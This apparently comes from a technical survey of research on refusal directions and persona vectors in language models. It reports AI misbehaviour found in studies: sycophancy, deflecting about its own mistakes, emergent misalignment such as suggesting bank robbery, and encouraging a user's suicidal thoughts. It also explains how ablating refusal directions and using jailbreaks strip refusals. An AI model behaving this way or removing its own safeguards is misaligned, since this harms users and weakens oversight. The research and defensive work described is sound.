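A difference in means at the instruction's last token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to slides that Zhao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead followed each request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the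 refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

That conclusion about the refusal direction is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal. When the request concerned a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but the model had probably not begun to classify bombs as harmless. A reader raised a similar point in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may simply elicit words of refusal. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because a vector that only promoted words of refusal could not have changed "No" to "Certainly".

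Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong, which suggests that the model represented the request as harmful and complied anyway. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. On requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

Two later papers support the separation but disagree somewhat about where in the network it occurs. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth in five model families, and that in Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied one multilingual model and found that the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at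 every layer.

### Refusal in other languages

The 2024 study used only English, so the refusal direction it found might have depended on English words. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated that study's instructions into 13 other languages. They tested models on 572 harmful requests in each language and translated the replies back into English for a classifier to judge.

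A refusal direction computed from English alone worked in all 14 languages, as did directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction led Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to answer roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception, as unmodified Gemma answered 57% of harmful requests in it, compared with 0.4% in English, and adding the English direction only halved the Yoruba rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in some languages because their activations separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. The table gives their figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

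| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

These numbers don't fit the explanation very well. German has the lowest separation in the table but almost as little compliance as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest separation and by far the most compliance. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that lie close together but aren't well separated from harmless ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* proposes instead that the middle layers detect harm in every language, but the late layers turn that detection into refusal more reliably in some languages than in others. An investigator with only an API could have measured the middle column of the table, but would have had no evidence for choosing between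 these explanations.

### One direction or many

If one vector can switch refusal on and off, others might too. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them with gradients instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them without changing replies to harmless prompts.

They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. Two vectors at right angles, b₁ and b₂, span a two-dimensional cone if every mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ with non-negative weights controls refusal. Adding more basis vectors gives cones of higher dimension. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the dimension grew, more of the 256 vectors they sampled from each cone failed to control refusal, though this increase was smaller in larger Qwen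 models than in smaller ones.

A cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusal. Ablating one vector leaves the activations' component along a perpendicular vector unchanged at that layer, but the next layer can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

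Several directions passed, each less effective than the last but all much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed more refusals than ablating the difference in means, which is good evidence that they work in partly different ways. The team optimized all of these directions toward the same target replies and acknowledges that this may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

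A model may refuse a request because the request is dangerous, needs a body or a missing attachment, or is too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that don't, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

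In Gemma the directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs near zero. Directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for refusals due to lack of ability or information formed another. However, steering with any of them had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The test used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Ten of the 11 directions raised the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts to at least 85% in every model. The manner of refusal did vary with the direction. Steering with the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

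Some of this similarity comes from strong steering, because when a model refuses nearly everything, we can't tell whether one direction is more selective than another. The team also tried weaker steering and reported a similar trade-off, with the non-safety directions taking effect a little more gradually. The remaining direction, from incomplete requests, is an exception. It raised refusals in Gemma, had a modest effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

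The categories differed more under ablation. On a pooled test, ablating a single category's direction reversed 0% to 74% of refusals, depending on the direction and the model. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. The safety direction most like that of Arditi and colleagues reversed only 2% to 14%. This is surprisingly low, since other teams removed most safety refusals with one direction, and Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. They used a quarter as many prompts as the 2024 study and did not screen every candidate separately for each category, so some of their directions may have been poor estimates.

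Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features, to explain why steering with different directions has similar effects. They looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small set of these features appeared in many categories, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Steering with the average of ten refusal features worked about as well as steering with a category's direction, while random features had much weaker effects. This suggests that the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features, which fits both their different angles and their similar effects.

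The 2024 result therefore holds in a narrower form. One well-chosen direction is often enough to control whether a chat model refuses, but it does not capture everything the model represents about refusing.

### The components that write the direction

Each part of a layer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can also test which parts add the refusal direction. A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied four open models of up to 24 billion weights. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of selected blocks and left the rest of the residual stream alone. They first edited every block before the chosen layer, then stopped editing blocks one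 at a time for as long as most of the effect remained.

A subset of the components, 11 of 39 (28%) in Qwen3-4B and 13 of 27 (48%) in Gemma 2 2B, was enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of steering the whole residual stream. The attention blocks contributed most of the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and some feed-forward blocks counteracted it.

As a check, Siu and colleagues steered only the components they had excluded. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, this produced harmful replies to 1.6% and 3.3% of harmful requests, so little of the mechanism lay outside the selected set. In Qwen3-4B the figure was 34.6%, so in that model the selected set is evidently sufficient but not the only route to refusal. They also varied their stopping rules and the order in which they removed components, and found similar sets that shared 8 to 12 components.

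### Models that reason before they answer

In the 2024 study, the first token a model produced was already part of its reply, so whatever determined a refusal had to happen before that token. Reasoning models write a long passage of reasoning before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) tested whether that passage affects refusal in four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five passages of reasoning and then five replies from each passage. An automatic grader scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

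The method compares how much a prompt's scores vary overall with how much they vary once the reasoning is fixed. If half the reasoning passages always lead to 0 and the other half always lead to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall and zero within each passage. Fixing the reasoning reduced the variation substantially in all four models. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation fell to an average of 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused. Many prompts led to refusal whatever the reasoning, so some refusals may be decided before the model starts to write.

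Yamaguchi and colleagues then took prompts where the passage clearly mattered, cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's reasoning, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome, and often the first sentence did. For a prompt about identity theft, all 15 continuations led to refusal when the reasoning opened by saying that someone was asking about it. The average score was 0.98 when the opening was about trying to figure out how someone might do it. A third opening, also about trying to figure something out, scored only 0.18, so that phrase alone does not explain the difference. In gpt-oss-20b the outcome was settled more gradually.

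The team also computed refusal directions for these models. Ablating them increased compliance with harmful requests in all four, but less reliably than in older chat models, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The single-direction account therefore applies less well to the kind of model companies now sell.

The experiments on reasoning text needed no activations. Customers of the closed models described earlier still can't run them, because the companies hide the reasoning and don't let customers rewrite it.

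### The effect of answer format

Many safety tests use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared one such test, a set of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, with an open-ended version without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time in the open-ended version, and Qwen3-8B about 1%. Both models almost never refused in the multiple-choice version, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in the open-ended one. Llama also chose the correct option about as often on those questions as on the rest.

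The team traced the effect to the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction lowered the probability that its reply began with a typical refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. The answer options alone did not have this effect.

Measurements along the refusal direction suggest that Llama never prepared a refusal, rather than preparing one that the instruction then overrode. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the roughly 0.03 for plainly benign text. The letter of the correct answer also became likely abruptly, around layers 15 to 18, without the usual build-up toward a refusal.

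Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal by disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing. The effect was small, since the model still nearly always answered. It hardly appeared in Qwen3-8B, where the difference in cosine similarity was also weak. Still, for both models, a multiple-choice score measures what the model knows and gives little information about whether it would refuse.

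### What an API shows of refusal

Someone with only API access could have made several of these findings. Reading replies is enough to measure refusal rates by language and the difference between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The wording of a refusal may also suggest whether the model refused because of the request's content or because it lacked information. Rewording a request and sampling again can show which phrases make refusal more likely.

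The text of a refusal doesn't show whether the model or a filter declined, unless the company labels its filter's refusals, as Anthropic does. Even with a label, the model may have been about to comply when the filter blocked its reply. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filter and look for the refusal direction in its activations.

API access also doesn't reveal why a model complied with a harmful request. The model may have detected the harm without refusing, as in some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied, or it may not have detected the harm at all. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded requests, points out that these failures need different remedies. A model that doesn't detect the harm needs more or better safety training data, while one that does needs a stronger link between detection and refusal. Refusal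 rates can't distinguish the two cases. An API user can ask the model separately whether the request is harmful, but the answer may not reflect what the model detected while complying. Internal access doesn't guarantee an answer either. The same study tried to distinguish the cases with a probe but withdrew the result because the probe was not reliable enough.

A refusal also does not show how close the model came to complying. Suppose one request has refusal log-odds of 7 and another has 14. The model would comply with the first about once in 1,100 attempts and with the second about once in 1.2 million. An investigator who sent each request 300 times would probably see only refusals. Token probabilities would reveal the difference without repeated sampling in a model that answers immediately, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models do not return them.

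A researcher with the weights can compute those log-odds, measure how far an activation extends along the refusal direction, or find how much steering it takes to reverse the reply. These measurements need calibrating for each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine similarity of 0.11 clearly indicated refusal because benign text scored 0.03, but in Qwen3-8B, refused and answered questions both scored close to zero.

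## Persona vectors

Refusals are easy to count, but a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder to measure because it comes in degrees and affects a whole reply. It can still have a direction in activation space. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such directions with a procedure that turns a short description of a trait into a vector. Researchers have since used persona vectors to predict a trait, to suppress it, to keep training from instilling it, and to find training examples that would instil it. An investigator with only an API can do some of this by other means, partly because the procedure itself depends heavily on text that has been judged for the trait.

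### From a description to a vector

The researcher begins with the name of a trait and a brief definition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of sycophancy, defined as excessive agreeableness and flattery. A strong language model then writes the other materials the procedure needs. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused the procedure, lists these as five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for a judge model that scores replies from 0 to 100.

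*Steering at the Source* (2026) includes prompts of this kind. For sycophancy, one prompt in each pair opens with "You are a Sycophancy assistant" and the other with "You are a helpful assistant", and each then describes the desired behaviour. The model under study answers 20 of the 40 questions under every prompt, which gives 100 combinations of prompt and question on each side. The researcher can use the judge's scores to drop replies that do not fit their prompt, such as a candid answer given despite an instruction to flatter.

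For each remaining reply, the researcher averages the residual stream at each layer over all the reply's tokens. The difference in means between the sycophantic and the plain replies is the candidate vector for that layer. The refusal direction in the previous section came instead from the tokens just before a reply. The researcher then steers with the candidates from different layers, keeps the one with the strongest effect, and checks it on the 20 questions held back. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) used layer 20 of 28 for sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B.

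The procedure doesn't need a chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied it to base models, which have only learned to continue text. It replaced the system prompts with descriptions of a character called Alex, and the models continued passages about what Alex would do.

The sycophantic replies come from a model prompted to flatter, so the vector may capture some role-playing along with the sycophancy that users meet in practice. The judge can't remove this, because role-played flattery also scores high.

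Only two steps, averaging the activations and choosing the layer by steering, require white-box access. An API customer can write the prompts, collect the replies and have a judge score them, which gives a measurement of the trait but no vector.

### Predicting a trait before the reply

A researcher can take a model's activation at the last token of a prompt and compute its score along the sycophancy vector. According to Lambert, this score predicts how sycophantic the reply will be. A company could use it to flag a conversation before the model replies.

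With API-only access, one can instead let the model reply and have a judge score the reply, repeating this several times if one sample is too noisy. This takes longer and costs more, but it measures the trait itself, and researchers use the same kind of judge to check that a persona vector works. Judged replies are therefore a good substitute for measuring how sycophantic a model is. A customer can also hold back a reply until the judge has scored it. The vector is better when a company wants to monitor every conversation but cannot afford to judge every reply.

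Questionnaires are cheaper than judged conversations but much less reliable. Feng and colleagues note that language models' answers about their own traits often don't match their behaviour. They therefore turned the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire, the BFI-44, into scenarios and had a judge rate the model's responses on a five-point scale. An API customer could use the adapted version just as easily.

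### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector tracks a single trait chosen in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more generally how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role that a model played convincingly. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, theatrical characters such as bards and tricksters lay towards one end, and reviewers and analysts towards the other. The model's default character, the Assistant, lay almost at the extreme of the analysts' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

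To see when models move along the axis, the team had other language models pose as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B came to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

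To test whether a position on the axis predicts bad behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave models 2,750 opening exchanges, each with a role and a harmless question, and followed every one with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant on the axis, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation, which makes it a useful warning sign but a poor basis for judging a single conversation. One reason is that the axis measures how far a persona is from the Assistant, not what kind of character it is. An angel and a demon lie about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

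The team fitted a regression to predict the position of each reply from the preceding user message alone, which a small separate model had converted into a vector representing its meaning. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Fitting it requires activations, so an API customer could not do the same for a closed model, but they could fit a similar regression to judges' scores. The result suggests that user messages contain much of the necessary information.

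The team also used the axis to hold models in place. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation x only if its score along the axis has dropped below a threshold τ:

x → x + max(τ − x·u, 0)u.

With a threshold of 5, an activation that scores 3 moves up to 5, while one that scores 6 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of scores from their role-playing data and capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On jailbreaks where the model is asked to adopt a harmful persona, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. API customers have no equivalent. They can have a judge stop a conversation that has gone wrong, or remind the model of its role, but the reminder is text that competes with the user's.

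### Steering against sycophancy

The steering formula from the first section suppresses a trait when the strength is negative. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether this requires a vector made specifically for that trait. They computed a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They compared it with three role vectors from the library of Lu and colleagues, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which were made without any data about sycophancy.

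In each of the test's 300 philosophical questions, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Gemma 2 27B chose the matching answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84%. The main measure was the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other. On average, steering towards the three roles reduced this measure 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. In Gemma, steering towards the Skeptic lowered the rate of matching answers by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the purpose-built vector.

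A vector that made the model contradict everyone would also do well on this test. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and with the Skeptic or Judge vector it still gave the correct fact every time. A more serious doubt is that random vectors of the same length also reduced Qwen's sycophancy. The three role vectors beat the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from its sensitivity to any disturbance rather than from scepticism.

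The names of the roles also didn't reliably predict the effect of steering. Steering towards a Peacekeeper or Collaborator did not consistently increase sycophancy. For two further critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, the team had to steer towards the role in Gemma but away from it in Qwen to get the same reduction. Several nearly perpendicular vectors can thus change the same trait, which makes it hard to justify calling one of them *the* sycophancy direction.

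The obvious API-only substitute for steering is a system prompt that tells the model to disagree when it has reason to. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work, including a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which prompting and fine-tuning outperformed steering. Lambert reports that fine-tuning on examples of a personality is more robust than prompting and also outperforms steering. A customer who wants a less flattering assistant should probably start with a prompt, which may be enough.

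Steering is more attractive when the prompt causes the problem. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it to deflect the affected user's questions. Steering towards honesty raised its honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, even though the instruction to deflect remained in the prompt. Adding an instruction to be honest might also have helped, but it would have conflicted with the instruction to deflect.

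### Combining traits

If traits correspond to directions, it should be possible to mix them by adding vectors. Feng and colleagues computed ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five, psychology's five standard dimensions of personality. They steered with weighted sums,

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₀v₁₀,

where a positive weight strengthens a trait and a negative one weakens it. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised the model's scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

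The vectors are only roughly independent. As expected, the vectors for opposite traits such as outgoing and solitary point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.84). But the nervous and careless vectors are also somewhat similar, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe lapses of attention. Making a model more nervous is therefore likely to make it somewhat more careless too.

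Traits also differ in how far they move. The table gives the judge's scores at four steering strengths.

| Trait | −1 | 0 (no steering) | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The dependable vector could barely raise its trait's score, which was already 93.5. The self-interested vector had little effect even though its trait's score had plenty of room to rise. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training, but the vector could also be poor, since a well-trained model may have produced few truly selfish replies from which to compute it.

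Steering scored 9.60 on PersonalityBench, an outside test, and fine-tuning scored 9.61. An API customer can ask for any mixture of traits in a prompt ("be outgoing but not especially kind") and have a judge check the result. Prompts have no numerical setting that raises a trait by a fixed amount, but few uses outside research need one.

### Too little, too much, and not at all

Steering has no noticeable effect at low strengths and ruins the text at high strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the output. Steering with strength α then adds αm to a token's logit, where m is a fixed number for each token that measures how strongly the vector favours it. A token's probability rises only while its m exceeds the average m, weighted by the current probabilities.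 As α grows, that average rises past the m of one token after another, and each token's probability then starts to fall.

Suppose a reply to a business plan can open with "This", "Good" or "Brilliant", which have logits of 2, 0 and −3. Suppose also that a sycophancy vector adds 0, 1 and 2 to these logits, respectively.

| Strength α | "This" | "Good" | "Brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
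| 2 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 3 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The probability of "Good" rises, peaks at a steering strength of about 2.5, then falls. Eventually the most favoured token takes nearly all the probability, and because the same push applies at every position, the model repeats itself. Kelkar and colleagues saw something similar when they steered Qwen strongly towards a Pacifist persona and it repeatedly wrote "the truth that is the truth". Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the peak's position depends on the prompt, so no single strength is ideal for every conversation. Real models have more layers between the steered layer and the output, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw the rise and fall when they tested eleven language models.

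Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how often steering avoids both failures. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million outputs in total. They counted an output as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, but success remained low across the whole range. Steering did worst on surface features such as emojis or capital letters, which a user can simply ask for in a prompt.

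Replies that look fine individually can also form a bad conversation. Herbster and colleagues ran conversations of five or ten turns and found that adding the same vector at every token made the model repeat sentences from earlier turns. It also reduced the model's general ability more than their two selective methods, which don't change a token's activation if it already lies on the desired side of a boundary. Activation capping follows the same principle, so the evidence favours intervening only where the activation has left the desired range.

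Some concepts do not respond to steering at any strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes testing for this beforehand by applying the logit lens at each layer and recording how often the correct next word already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. For example, the continent a place belongs to was easy to read with the logit lens and easy to steer, while whether a number is odd or even was neither easy to read nor easy to steer.

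Billa distinguishes two reasons for failure. The model may not represent the concept at that layer, in which case no method will work. Or it may represent the concept in a form that a more complex probe can read but that does not align with the output. In that case a difference in means fails, but another kind of vector might succeed. The test requires one-token answers, which sycophancy does not have, so it remains unclear how well the method would predict the steering of personality traits.

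Fan and colleagues' method covers longer replies. The steered model writes up to six tokens, the unsteered model processes the same tokens, and a classifier uses the differences to predict whether the full reply will be understeered, successful or oversteered. With difference-in-means vectors, the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect prediction) was about 0.80 for concepts from its training data and 0.72 for new ones. That is accurate enough to narrow the search for a suitable steering strength, but someone still has to read the replies.

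### Persona features and emergent misalignment

A model's personality can also change by accident during training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. They discovered it by reading the model's replies, but the replies didn't show why training on insecure code would make the model malicious.

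In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause inside the model.

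1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and recorded the average activation of every feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased them and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly, to work out what each one represented.

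The most effective feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others tracked sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many characters, including bad ones, from its original training text. Making a bad character more active is an easy way for the model to fit bad advice in training, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

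Unlike persona vectors, which start from a named trait, this method starts from a change in the model and names it afterwards, so it is better suited to finding unexpected changes. But OpenAI's team acknowledges that its case was easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that brought it out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal.

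The toxic persona feature also revealed the problem at a lower share of bad data than the test questions did. When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared in replies once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. An outsider who put the same questions to a model trained on 5% bad data would have passed it, though a larger set of questions might have caught the problem sooner.

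An investigator with only API access can reproduce emergent misalignment if the provider sells fine-tuning, but has no substitute for searching the model's internal features. The closest alternative is reading the model's written reasoning. After training that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that it was taking on a "bad boy" persona, but customers no longer see such reasoning in full.

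The damage was easy to undo in this case. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the misaligned GPT-4o scored 0.1% on the misalignment test. This repair requires fine-tuning but not access to the activations.

### Steering during training

A developer can also try to stop the trait from forming, rather than repair the model afterwards. In preventative steering, the developer *adds* the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it when training is over. Fine-tuning on sycophantic data normally adjusts the weights until the model produces sycophantic text. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy, training should change the weights less in that direction, and the model should behave more like it did before fine-tuning once the vector is removed.

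The reverse experiment supports this reasoning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a test by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a model away from a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment afterwards rose from about 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. Removing the component along the persona direction, instead of steering against it, also reduced misalignment.

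In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared steering during and after training on a practical task. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, using 20 phrasings of each. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 6% to 93%, but it also became more prone to hallucination, or making things up. Steering against hallucination after training returned the trait to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while steering after training lowered that score considerably.

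Tang and colleagues checked what else preventative steering changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination, which produced trait scores between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait score at the highest steering strength, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test set succeeded without and with steering.

| Trait in the training data | Model | Trait score with steering | HarmBench success without steering | HarmBench success with steering |
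|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may mostly have prevented that. The changes with the sycophancy vector were smaller and depended on the test. For Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench figure stayed the same, but compliance with unsafe requests from another set, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes. Each figure comes from one run,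 so the small differences are uncertain.

The trait itself was also harder to change here than in the earlier experiment. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, and the two experiments used different training data. Either difference could explain this.

A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot add vectors during training, as preventative steering requires, but can change the training text. In inoculation prompting, the customer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out after training, so the instruction takes the place of the vector. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that this did not meaningfully reduce drift towards narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic answers when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on school mathematics. This is weak evidence against inoculation prompting, because mathematics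 problems have little obvious connection to those traits. Penalizing the model for departing from its original probabilities did prevent drift, but that requires control over the training procedure. For now, inoculation prompting is a substitute of doubtful strength for preventative steering, and it is available only to people who can fine-tune.

### Screening training data

A developer may prefer to find the harmful examples before training on them. Persona vectors offer a measure for this, the projection difference. For a training example with prompt p and reply y, let y′ be the reply that the model would give by itself, and let a(p, y) be the average activation over the reply. The measure is

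v·[a(p, y) − a(p, y′)].

If the model's own comment on a business plan scores 1 along the sycophancy vector and the training reply scores 4, the difference is 3, and training on that example should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own comment already scores 4, the difference is zero, and training on the example should not make the model more sycophantic.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such rankings by retraining models. They built four datasets, each half benign and half flawed, with flaws ranging from bad medical advice to arithmetic mistakes. They ranked the examples by their expected effect on a trait, either evil or sycophancy, then trained on different portions and had a judge score the resulting models. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a worse model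 than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on the selected portion gave roughly ten times that.

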